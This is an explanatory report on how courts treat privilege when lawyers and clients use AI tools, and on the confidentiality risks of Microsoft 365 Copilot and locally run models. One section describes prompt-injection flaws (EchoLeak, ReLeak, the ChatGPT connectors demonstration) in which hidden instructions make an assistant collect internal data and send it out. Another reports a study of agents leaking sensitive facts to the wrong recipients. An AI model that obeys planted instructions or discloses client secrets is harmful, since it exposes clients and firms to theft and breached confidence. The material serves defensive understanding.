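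Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026), in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, responded that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, which breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summarising. In their general conclusions, they warned that an upload might justify a referral to the lawyer's regulator and should in any event be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority.

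The tribunal did not refer anyone to a regulator for uploading material to ChatGPT. Mohammed had already reported himself to two regulators over the false citation, and he said he would tell them and his clients about his use of ChatGPT. The tribunal referred the solicitor in Munir's own case to the SRA for false citations and for failing to supervise the brother who had drafted the document.

The judges' remark about privilege, which began "We also observe", was *obiter*, meaning that the result did not depend on it and it does not bind other courts. The Home Office had not asked to see Mohammed's emails, and the tribunal had no privilege claim to decide. It was still the first time an English court or tribunal had commented directly on the question, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

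A more senior judge has since taken a similar view. According to the law firm Bates Wells, the Chancellor of the High Court said in a speech in April that privilege was unlikely to attach to exchanges with public AI models, because such exchanges do not appear to be confidential, but that using a secure model was unlikely to affect privilege. A speech does not bind courts either, but a solicitor would be unwise to rely on the High Court disagreeing with him.

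### Is ChatGPT the public domain?

The Chancellor's version is easier to defend than the tribunal's. Nothing in the decision suggests that Mohammed had created a shared link or that anyone outside OpenAI could read the letters.

The tribunal's labels are also misleading. Software is open source if its developer publishes the code, which OpenAI does not do for ChatGPT. An open-weight model running on a firm's own machines is much closer to open source, yet it need not send client material to anyone. The product's name is not a reliable guide to confidentiality either, because Copilot has a consumer version and ChatGPT has an enterprise version. A solicitor who followed the tribunal's advice literally could paste a client's file into a personal Copilot account and believe it was safe.

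This error affects the legal reasoning. Publication would end privilege because nothing secret would remain, but the effect of disclosure to one company depends on whether that company received the text in confidence. English courts have accepted that a client can show someone a privileged document in confidence without losing privilege against everybody else. The tribunal's conclusion about Mohammed's ChatGPT account might still be right, because OpenAI's consumer terms allow training and staff review under some conditions, which makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI received the text in confidence. But a firm cannot use the public-domain reasoning to judge whether privilege survives uploading to an account with a confidentiality clause.

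The judges also treated Mohammed's emails to his clients the same way as the Home Office decision letters the emails explained. The emails were very probably privileged. The letters were confidential, but they can hardly have been privileged against the Home Office, which wrote them and was the opposing party.

### The comparison with email

Curl and Kshirsagar accept the result in *Heppner* but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude is not a lawyer. Law firms keep privileged documents in cloud storage without losing privilege, if the service helps them do legal work and the supplier takes reasonable care. Curl and Kshirsagar say Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's reasoning could apply to any document that a client wrote in online software.

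They also point to cases in which courts relied on users' expectations rather than written terms. New Jersey's highest court held that an employee who opened her personal email on a work computer kept her privilege, despite her employer's policy on monitoring internet use. In 2024 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Rakoff held that Google's terms did not remove a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

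In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality. She acknowledged that the email cases she cited concern government searches, which fall under different law. She also thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, because companies design them to invite people to confide. This is her weakest argument, because the design explains why people tell chatbots so much but doesn't make the provider any more likely to keep it confidential.

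*Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Milbank, defends the result as unsurprising and argues that email has legal protection that consumer chatbots probably lack. The US Stored Communications Act limits civil subpoenas to email and cloud storage providers and requires the government to get a warrant or court order. The lawyers doubt that a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of chats if the act covered them. They add that most consumer AI policies do not mention confidentiality, and that OpenAI's policies let it disclose chats to government authorities or "industry peers" at its own discretion.

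The critics are right that a clause allowing disclosure to the authorities cannot by itself destroy confidentiality. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* notes that many AI tools, including enterprise versions, have such a clause. If the clause were enough, hardly any online service would be safe for privileged documents.

But Rakoff also relied on a better reason, Anthropic's use of conversations for training. An email provider stores a message so that the user can reread it, whereas a company that trains on a conversation uses it for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it confidential. Google's consumer terms show why the choice of test matters. According to the Milbank lawyers, Google discloses chats to third parties only where legal demands make it reasonably necessary, a narrower right than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Yet Google trains on consumer chats and warns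 users that reviewers may see them.

A court that follows Rakoff will at least need to know which terms applied to the account. The Milbank lawyers point out that the government quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing that it governed Heppner's account. Rakoff also did not discuss whether Heppner's settings let Anthropic train on his chats, and he ruled before the defence could file a written opposition. A firm that relies on an enterprise contract should be able to prove at short notice which account its staff used on a given date and which terms covered it then.

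### If the lawyer had asked for it

Rakoff left open the possibility that privilege could have applied if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer advise a client.

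Curl and Kshirsagar find this hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Rakoff treated Claude as mere software when he explained why nobody can have a professional relationship with it, as a third party when he considered confidentiality, and here as something like an accountant.

An instruction from a lawyer would have solved only part of Heppner's problem. He would have prepared his documents at counsel's request, as Rakoff required for work product, and could more easily have shown that he was seeking legal advice. But Anthropic's privacy policy would still have applied to his account, leaving the confidentiality objection unanswered. The same objection applies when a lawyer tells a client to run papers through a personal Claude account.

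The Milbank lawyers recommend that the lawyer supply an enterprise account, record the instruction to use it, choose the documents the client may analyse, and receive everything the tool produces. They acknowledge that no court has tested this approach. The instruction has to come before the client uses the tool, because Rakoff asked whether the conversations were privileged when they took place. The Milbank lawyers also warn executives who have their own lawyer in a company investigation not to use the company's chatbot, because the company controls the chats and any privilege in them.

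Under *Kovel*, accountants and consultants whom a lawyer brings in to help advise a client may be working under the client's privilege, which lasts only if they keep the material confidential. If one of these accountants pastes the client's ledgers into a personal ChatGPT account, an opponent could make the same argument the government made against Heppner.

### Later rulings on work product

Most judges who have considered work product since February have sided with Patti. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call *Heppner* "the lone outlier". They say the civil courts distinguished it because Heppner had acted without his lawyers, but Patti's order does not mention *Heppner*. Dominguez Braswell did distinguish it, partly for that reason and partly because the civil rule protects a party's own work.

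*Warner* and *Morgan* both involved people without lawyers, who have to be their own advocates. On 3 June, the Texas Business Court extended the protection to a company with lawyers in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Judge Grant Dorfman read the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private and expressly rejected Rakoff's approach. The Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", so it did not matter that a non-lawyer had written the prompts.

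A day later, a state court on Long Island considered a subpoena that the plaintiffs in a business dispute had served on OpenAI. They wanted prompts, uploads and answers from the account of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself. Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found *Morgan* more persuasive than *Heppner* and quashed the subpoena. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation. State judges in New York are not bound by Rakoff's reading of federal law, so chats that are protected in state court could still be open to the other side in federal court.

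The protection does not cover everything a litigant does with AI. In October a federal court in Florida, in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, refused blanket protection for a defendant's conversations with AI platforms. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court did not require a lawyer's direction but did require the defendant to show that each document was prepared for litigation.

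A Massachusetts judge refused protection to a man in a dispute over a $2 million promissory note, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). He had emailed the loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft letter. His lawyer was not involved, and the judge distinguished *Morgan*.

Even where the analysis is protected from disclosure, the material uploaded to the tool may not be. Dorfman ordered the plaintiff in *Tate* to disclose which discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT, including any covered by the protective order, and to produce some pages that were not work product. Dominguez Braswell required Morgan to name any AI tool he had used on the other side's confidential information, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

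Expert witnesses, including accountants and consultants who testify in court, have even less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports on a federal judge's ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them. Nobody had kept a complete record. A firm that sets short retention periods to protect its clients could also lack a complete record unless it saves an expert's prompts separately.

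### Opponents' documents and enterprise accounts

In litigation, a firm also holds the other side's confidential material, usually under a protective order. US judges now distinguish between types of AI account mainly in these orders.

Dominguez Braswell rewrote the order in *Morgan* to bar confidential information from any AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also let the provider share inputs with another company only where that is essential to the service and the company accepts equally strict obligations, and it must require the provider to delete the material on request. The party using the tool must keep written proof of these protections. She acknowledged that the conditions rule out most free and low-cost tools, and that enterprise accounts which meet them may be too expensive for someone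 without a lawyer. A law firm with a good enterprise contract could probably comply, though it would need to check the clause on subcontractors.

In July 2025, a federal court in Minnesota issued an order in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* that the law firm Fredrikson describes as an absolute bar on putting confidential data into generative AI platforms, including secure enterprise services. Lawyers therefore have to read the protective order in each new case before they use their firm's approved tool.

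A ruling of 2 December 2026 applied this kind of restriction to AI agents. Airbnb had given confidential files to Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case. He gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing them, using a desktop workspace tied to his ChatGPT account. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive, though he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, and that Tillman had broken the order by not first certifying the required safeguards. An associate who let an agent organize a deal folder would probably not succeed with Tillman's argument.

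None of these decisions settles whether privileged advice stays privileged after it is uploaded to an enterprise AI account. According to the National Law Review, the most important case still to come is one in which the client has a lawyer and uses an enterprise tool. Crowell & Moring's list contains no such ruling, but it also omits *Tate* and *Assini*, so it may have missed one.

Whether privilege applies will probably depend on who uses the tool. According to the Milbank lawyers, an employee of a client company who asks an enterprise chatbot a legal question still faces two of Rakoff's objections, that the chatbot is not a lawyer and that it disclaims legal advice. A lawyer who uses an enterprise chatbot to work on existing advice faces only the question of waiver. If the contract forbids training and promises confidentiality, the lawyer has the better argument on Rakoff's privacy-policy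 reasoning and on the Chancellor's remarks, but would have to overcome Rakoff's broader statement about sharing with "any other third party".

The Milbank lawyers also caution against trusting a plan's name. They say consumer privacy policies can govern some products for professional use, including ChatGPT Pro, Claude Team and Gemini Enterprise Starter. Anthropic's documents treat Claude Team as a business product, so the warning may be out of date or too broad for that plan. A firm can avoid arguing over which terms applied by keeping a dated copy of the terms it accepted and a record of which matters its lawyers worked on in each account.

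## Microsoft 365 Copilot: approved assistants that read the firm's files

The London tribunal recommended Microsoft Copilot for summarising client letters because it thought ChatGPT was unsafe. If a firm buys Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, a business contract governs what Microsoft may do with the text. But it also searches the firm's own email, chats and documents, so it can reveal a client's secret to someone without anyone uploading it.

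### How Copilot finds an answer

Suppose a trainee solicitor asks Copilot for examples of clauses that pay the seller of a business a bonus. Microsoft describes the steps roughly as follows.

1. Copilot searches the firm's Microsoft 365 data for relevant emails, chats and documents, but only among items that the trainee has permission to open.
2. It adds text from what it finds to the trainee's question, which Microsoft calls "grounding".
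3. It sends the enlarged prompt to a language model.
4. It shows the trainee the model's answer and saves the exchange in the trainee's chat history.

The model does not need to be trained on the firm's files, because Copilot sends it the relevant passages with the question. According to Microsoft, the data stays within the Microsoft 365 service, which already holds the files being searched. Microsoft therefore receives little it did not have before.

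The new risk is mostly that confidential material will leak within the firm, for example when Copilot quotes a client's file to a colleague who has no right to see it.

### Permissions that nobody reviewed

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can open far more files than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has checked for years.

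Suppose that in 2021 a secretary gave the whole firm access to a folder of deal documents so that the print room could get one of them. This did no harm for five years because nobody had a reason to look there. Then a trainee asks Copilot about bonus clauses, and it quotes one from the folder, along with the buyer's name and the price. The trainee was not looking for anything secret and may not realise that the deal is still unannounced.

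Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people. An employee might need days to find a redundancy plan in a badly organised file store, but Copilot needs seconds. Bargury also said he had seen many cases of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He named none of them, and Zenity sells software for policing agents, but Microsoft's warning supports the general point.

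Few firms seem to have prepared well. In a Syskit study, only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). In a CoreView survey of security leaders, two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). Syskit and CoreView both sell tools for managing Microsoft 365.

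### Barriers between clients

Law firms put barriers between teams acting for competitors, partly by telling them not to look at each other's files and partly by setting folder permissions. A firm also needs a barrier when it hires a lawyer from the other side of a case, and an accounting firm may need one when it audits one company and advises its rival.

Before Copilot, a mistake in the permissions often did no damage, because the people the barrier excluded knew not to open the restricted folders. Now a lawyer who stays out of those folders can still breach the barrier by asking Copilot an ordinary question. The firm can at least find out what happened, since Microsoft lets organisations keep audit records of prompts, answers and the content Copilot referred to.

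Correct permissions don't prevent leaks between clients when the same person properly works for both. A tax partner may advise a dozen companies in one industry and have the right to open all their files. If she asks Copilot to draft a note for one of them on how such companies usually structure their royalties, the draft may describe another client's arrangements, which she is entitled to read but the client receiving the note is not.

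### Emails labelled confidential

Organisations can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and documents and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026 the rule failed for some emails.

Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails whose labels should have prevented it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), by the Office 365 for IT Pros team, which writes a handbook for administrators, quotes Microsoft's notice of 3 February (CW1226324). Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by 24 February.

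The roll-out began about a week before The Register covered the fault on 18 February, so press coverage probably did not hurry the repair, although Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* suggests it did. A fairer criticism is that almost three weeks passed between the first complaint and the roll-out. The fault may be older than the complaint, and Office 365 for IT Pros wanted Microsoft to explain whether it had always existed or a change had introduced it.

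In a statement that Neowin reproduces, Microsoft describes the emails as ones the user had written and says nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. On that account, no colleague or outsider learned anything, and Microsoft's servers already held the emails. But a sent reply usually includes the earlier messages, so Copilot was presumably processing clients' emails too, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

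The notice also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. According to GMX, the NHS told BBC News that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed. When Particle.news summarised the case in *Microsoft Confirms Copilot Bug That Let AI Summarize Confidential Emails*, Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected. Customers were paying for 15 million Copilot seats at the time.

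The main damage to a professional firm would be a broken promise to a client. Some clients forbid any AI processing of their matters, and lawyers at a firm that relied on the label to comply could have broken that rule for weeks without knowing. A summary can also reach more people than the original email did if an associate pastes it into an unlabelled note.

### Instructions hidden in a document

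The enlarged prompt mixes the user's question with text from other people, some of whom may be strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a document or email, which the assistant reads and mistakenly follows.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot collect internal material and send it out, without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. The repair took five months. Aim found the flaw in January, Microsoft tried a fix in April, and further problems turned up in May.

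Two months later, researchers demonstrated a similar weakness in ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as Google Drive. Hidden text in a shared document could make ChatGPT search the victim's files for access keys and send them to an outside server. OpenAI quickly repaired the flaw they had demonstrated, according to The Decoder. The method could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but that would be enough to reveal the name of a takeover target.

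Researchers have kept finding such flaws in Copilot. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that the security company Varonis had found a chain of them, called CoSnitch, and that Microsoft had fixed them on its own servers. In December, Cato AI Labs published three more, called ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

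Nobody has reported a real theft through any of the flaws described here. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to hackers and a "campaign", but researchers built the attacks, and Cato knows of no use by criminals. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, another AI-generated entry in its incident database, treats the connector flaw as an incident with realised harm, but the only use it describes is the demonstration.

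The lack of known thefts is not very strong evidence that there were none. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of EchoLeak, lists no exploitation, but the US cybersecurity agency made that assessment three days after the flaw became public. Adir Gruss of Aim told Goldman that the attack concealed where the instructions had come from, so a victim would have had little to notice. A large-scale theft would probably have come to light by now, but one aimed at a single law firm might not have.

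Gruss attributes the flaw to the way AI agents handle "trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". Law firms are more exposed to this than most businesses because much of their work is reading documents from strangers and opponents.

### Telling the wrong person

An assistant can also leak a secret without an attacker, by including too much in a message its user asked for. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, measures how often this happens in 125 constructed office scenarios where an AI agent has to look up information and send it to someone. In each, the agent can find four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not have, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept.

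The recipient was the sender's superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone elsewhere in the organisation ("diagonal") or an outsider, with 25 scenarios for each. A language model, GPT-5.2, simulated the email, calendar and chat systems and then judged which facts appeared in the message. Its judgements matched those of human checkers 83% to 91% of the time.

The recipient columns show the percentage of sensitive facts that each model disclosed. The last two columns are averages over all the scenarios.

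| Model | Superior | Subordinate | Peer | Diagonal | Outsider | Messages with any leak | Needed facts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 21 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 5 | 17 | 14 | 2 | 26 | 95 |
| o3 | 21 | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 32 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 7 | 18 | 13 | 4 | 28 | 93 |
| Grok-3 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 34 | 21 | 51 | 95 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 27 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 43 | 88 |
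| Kimi-K2 | 24 | 13 | 20 | 13 | 3 | 31 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 21 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 53 |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipients needed. An agent can avoid leaks by sharing less, and models that passed on more of the needed facts tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (0.40).

The models generally shared too much with superiors and were more cautious with subordinates and outsiders. Each column covers 25 scenarios, so small differences for one model mean little. GPT-5 leaked something to a superior in nine scenarios and to a subordinate in six.

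The outsider column matters most to a professional firm, and its low percentages somewhat understate the risk. GPT-5 disclosed only 4% of the sensitive facts to outsiders, but 17% of its messages to them contained at least one such fact. A letter to the other side that reveals the client's lowest price harms the client even if it discloses nothing else.

Longer context made this worse. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 more facts to handle, from one of each kind up to twelve, it leaked a smaller share of the sensitive ones, but more of its messages contained a leak. For example, if an agent leaks a lone secret 20% of the time but each of twelve secrets only 8% of the time, 63% of its messages with twelve secrets would contain at least one leak, assuming the leaks are independent. Longer documents raised both the share of sensitive facts leaked and the share of messages with a leak, and a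 real matter file is much longer than anything in the test.

Users can also raise the risk unintentionally, through instructions that an associate in a hurry is likely to give. GPT-5 leaked more when asked to be thorough, and the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled when the user listed sources for it to consult.

The scenarios were invented, and the nine models included none from Claude or Gemini. None was newer than GPT-5, so today's assistants may do better. The agents sent their messages without anyone reading them first, whereas a lawyer who checks Copilot's draft would catch some leaks. But she would have to recognise that a fact is secret, which is harder when it comes from a file she has never opened.

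### Narrowing what the assistant can find

Cleaning up permissions is slow, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends limiting Copilot's access early to allow time for the rest of the cleanup. It also advises setting sensible limits on company-wide sharing links, which automatically make a document available to Copilot.

A firm can quickly limit what Copilot reaches by using Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that comes with Copilot licences and hides chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, from Copilot. The setting does not change who can open a file. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025), Copilot can still use a document from a hidden site while the user has it open in Word. A law firm could hide every client site on the first day and unhide each one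 after checking its member list.

There seems to be no published comparison of accidental disclosures before and after such a clean-up. The argument for doing one is that Copilot cannot quote a file its search does not reach.

The tax partner needs a different safeguard, because her permissions are already correct. If each matter has its own workspace, and the assistant searches only that workspace while she works on the matter, another client's royalties cannot get into her draft. In *CI-Work*, GPT-5 sent fewer messages containing leaks when it was given fewer facts, which indirectly supports this approach. Separate workspaces would not keep a client's lowest price out of a letter to the other side, since both belong to the same matter, so somebody still has to read the letter. An assistant running on the firm's own machines would need the same separation.

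### Labels that software enforces

Fu and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information. The share of messages with a leak fell from 28% to 21%, but the share of needed facts conveyed fell from 93% to 81%. More reasoning barely helped, and the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones.

Under a DLP rule, Microsoft's software withholds the text of a labelled item from the model, so the model cannot disclose it, however a user or an attacker words the request. Office 365 for IT Pros tested this after the February repair by sending a labelled email about an invented project and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

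Labelling a file "Highly Confidential" does not restrict Copilot unless a rule enforces the label, as Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*. Even with a rule, Microsoft acknowledges several gaps. A blocked item can still appear among an answer's sources, where a title such as "Corvane offer for Brennfeld, final" would reveal the deal. The rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files that users upload into a prompt. It originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but Microsoft scheduled an extension to labelled Office files everywhere, including on laptops, for 2026, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*.

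Encryption is a stricter control, because Copilot can work with an encrypted file only if the user has the right to extract its text as well as view it. By withholding the extraction right, a firm can let people read a document without letting Copilot use it. Readers then can't copy text from the document either, so this suits board papers better than working drafts.

After the fault in early 2026, a firm that has promised clients it will keep their emails away from AI should not assume that its rule works. It can repeat the test with the invented project every month, putting copies in the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts. Office 365 for IT Pros considered Sent Items an obvious folder to check and wondered how Microsoft tests its software before release.

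### Limiting what goes out

In the ReLeak attacks, stolen data left through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. An assistant that cannot load images or open links from unfamiliar sites is therefore much less useful to a thief, even if it follows the hidden instructions. The evidence that such limits work is mixed, since Copilot's documented block on outgoing traffic from its code environment failed in these attacks. Customers also depend on Microsoft to set and repair most of these limits, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

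Administrators can do more about incoming content. In the summer of 2026 Microsoft began offering a setting, off by default, that excludes emails from outside senders from Copilot's sources, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview*. It should keep out the kind of email that EchoLeak and ReLeak relied on. But a law firm's clients are outside senders too, so with the setting on, Copilot could no longer summarise their emails. The setting also would not stop instructions in a document saved to the firm's files, the route used in the ChatGPT demonstration.

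Microsoft is also testing a rule that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains a recognisable item such as a passport number. The rule misses the same kinds of material as other pattern-matching.

Permissions also limit what an attack can expose, because an assistant under an attacker's control can still reach only what its user can open. If the trainee's account can open three matters instead of three thousand, a successful attack through that account exposes only the clients in those three matters.

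## Running models on the firm's own machines

Copilot's customers depend on Microsoft to fix the product's faults, and ChatGPT's customers depend on OpenAI to delete data as promised. A firm can avoid relying on either company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines with free software such as Ollama. The associate could have translated the merger agreement this way without sending it to OpenAI.

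Suppliers use "private" for several arrangements, and the people who could read the agreement are different in each.

### Who could read the text

If an associate gives a confidential agreement to a model that runs on their laptop, the agreement stays on that machine unless something else copies it. The associate, the firm's IT staff and anyone who breaks into the laptop can read it. The chat program may save its history in a folder that the laptop backs up to an online service, so the firm has to check where that folder is.

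A model on the firm's own server can be larger than one on an employee's computer and can serve everyone at the firm. Text sent to it crosses only the firm's network, but the server's administrators can usually read it.

In a private cloud account, the firm rents a computer from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and installs the model there. The model's developer receives nothing, but the cloud company receives the text. The text must be unencrypted while the model processes it, so someone who controls the physical machine could in principle read it. The contract normally forbids that, though a court could order the company to hand over whatever the firm has stored there. The extra risk is small for a firm that already keeps all its documents with the same company.

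A server with an internet connection can send data out if somebody misconfigures it or breaks in, even on the firm's own premises. Cognetryx, which sells AI systems for customers' own premises, therefore overstates the protection when it argues that data on a firm's own hardware "physically can't leave". It is right that some "private" cloud products protect data only through policy commitments.

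Confidential computing lets a firm rent a computer without trusting the owner's staff. The processor encrypts the memory that the model uses, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program that is running, and the firm's software sends a confidential document only if the firm has approved that version of the program. The firm still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program. The approved program was the weak point in the break-in at NEAR AI.

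### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer has to hold all of them in fast memory. The space needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, so 70 billion parameters at one byte each take 70 GB. Developers usually publish models at one or two bytes per parameter. Users can round the numbers to half a byte each, which reduces the 70 GB to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

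The sizes below come from *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Cohere's report on its own translation model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte | Memory at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| North Small Translate (Cohere) | 218 billion | 218 GB | 109 GB |
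| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 743 billion | 743 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A well-equipped laptop can hold the smallest of these models. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would almost fill four graphics cards with 96 GB each, and Kimi K3 would need fifteen. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word it writes, which makes it faster, but the rest must still be in memory.

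The text a model processes also takes up memory. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A 500-page bundle of documents with 500 words a page contains 250,000 words, or roughly 330,000 tokens. Many models cannot take in that much at once, and those that can must store intermediate results for every token and look them up as they write.

A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers might store two sets of 1,024 values per layer for each token, at two bytes a value. Each token would then take 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. A document bundle of about 330,000 tokens would take about 108 GB, more than the 70 GB needed for the parameters at one byte each. Many newer models use designs that need much less memory.

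Lawyers can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs separate working memory for their own documents. On the same assumptions, ten lawyers with a forty-page contract each would need about 87 GB in total. A server sized for one user may be unusable when several lawyers use it at once.

The alternative is to search the bundle and give the model only the relevant passages. That needs far less memory, but the model cannot use a passage that the search missed.

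### Translation

Kocmi and colleagues tested open-weight models and two hosted services on texts from the 2026 edition of an annual machine translation competition. GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model, scored the translations out of 100. Separate tests used a single 9,900-word English text or measured the share of glossary terms that each system translated as instructed.

| System | All languages | European languages | 9,900-word text | Glossary terms followed (%) |
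|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 82.0 | 48.9 | 89.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 20.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepL (hosted) | 81.4 | 82.3 | 56.5 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 73.5 | 19.4 | 92.1 |
| Google Translate (hosted) | 68.2 | 68.0 | 21.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.9 | 59.9 | 28.9 | 89.2 |

Cohere's translation model was about as good as DeepL for European languages, and a firm can run it on two large graphics cards. The model that fits on a laptop scored almost nine points lower. Cohere was testing its own product, and its report discloses that the lead author helps to organise the competition that supplied the test texts. The organisers published those texts only after Cohere had finished the model, so it cannot have been trained on them.

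The results for the long text matter more to the associate because a merger agreement is usually longer than 9,900 words, and most of the open-weight models did badly at translating that much in one request. The software could send the agreement clause by clause, but the model might then translate a defined term such as "Completion" in two ways. A glossary of defined terms should prevent most of these inconsistencies, and the open-weight models in the table followed a glossary far more reliably than DeepL did.

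Cohere's comparison leaves out the leading general-purpose hosted models. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scoring system that ranked entries to the same competition. It ranked GPT-5.5 consistently near the top and small open models (9 to 20 billion parameters) near the bottom. Human translations made by post-editing (correcting a draft) had the best average rank.

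A lawyer needs someone to make those corrections whichever system the firm uses. Human evaluators who checked one strong system's work on the 2026 texts found at least one major error in 24% of segments, and in 37% for German.

### Reviewing contracts and accounts

In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten small open-weight models on contract review, because government inspectors cannot send confidential files to a hosted service. For each of 123 contracts, the models classified 17 statements as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the text. The models ran at half a byte per parameter, which made them small enough for fairly cheap consumer hardware.

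The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time and gave about three wrong answers per contract. An older, much smaller model trained on labelled contracts scored 86.9%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 46.3%.

The models were weakest at spotting contradictions, which are often what a reviewing lawyer most wants to find. Gemma's F1 score for contradictions was 0.44, still higher than the trained model's 0.36. Gemma's internal probabilities did not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so a firm cannot use them to decide which answers to check. Baratov and colleagues did not test any hosted models.

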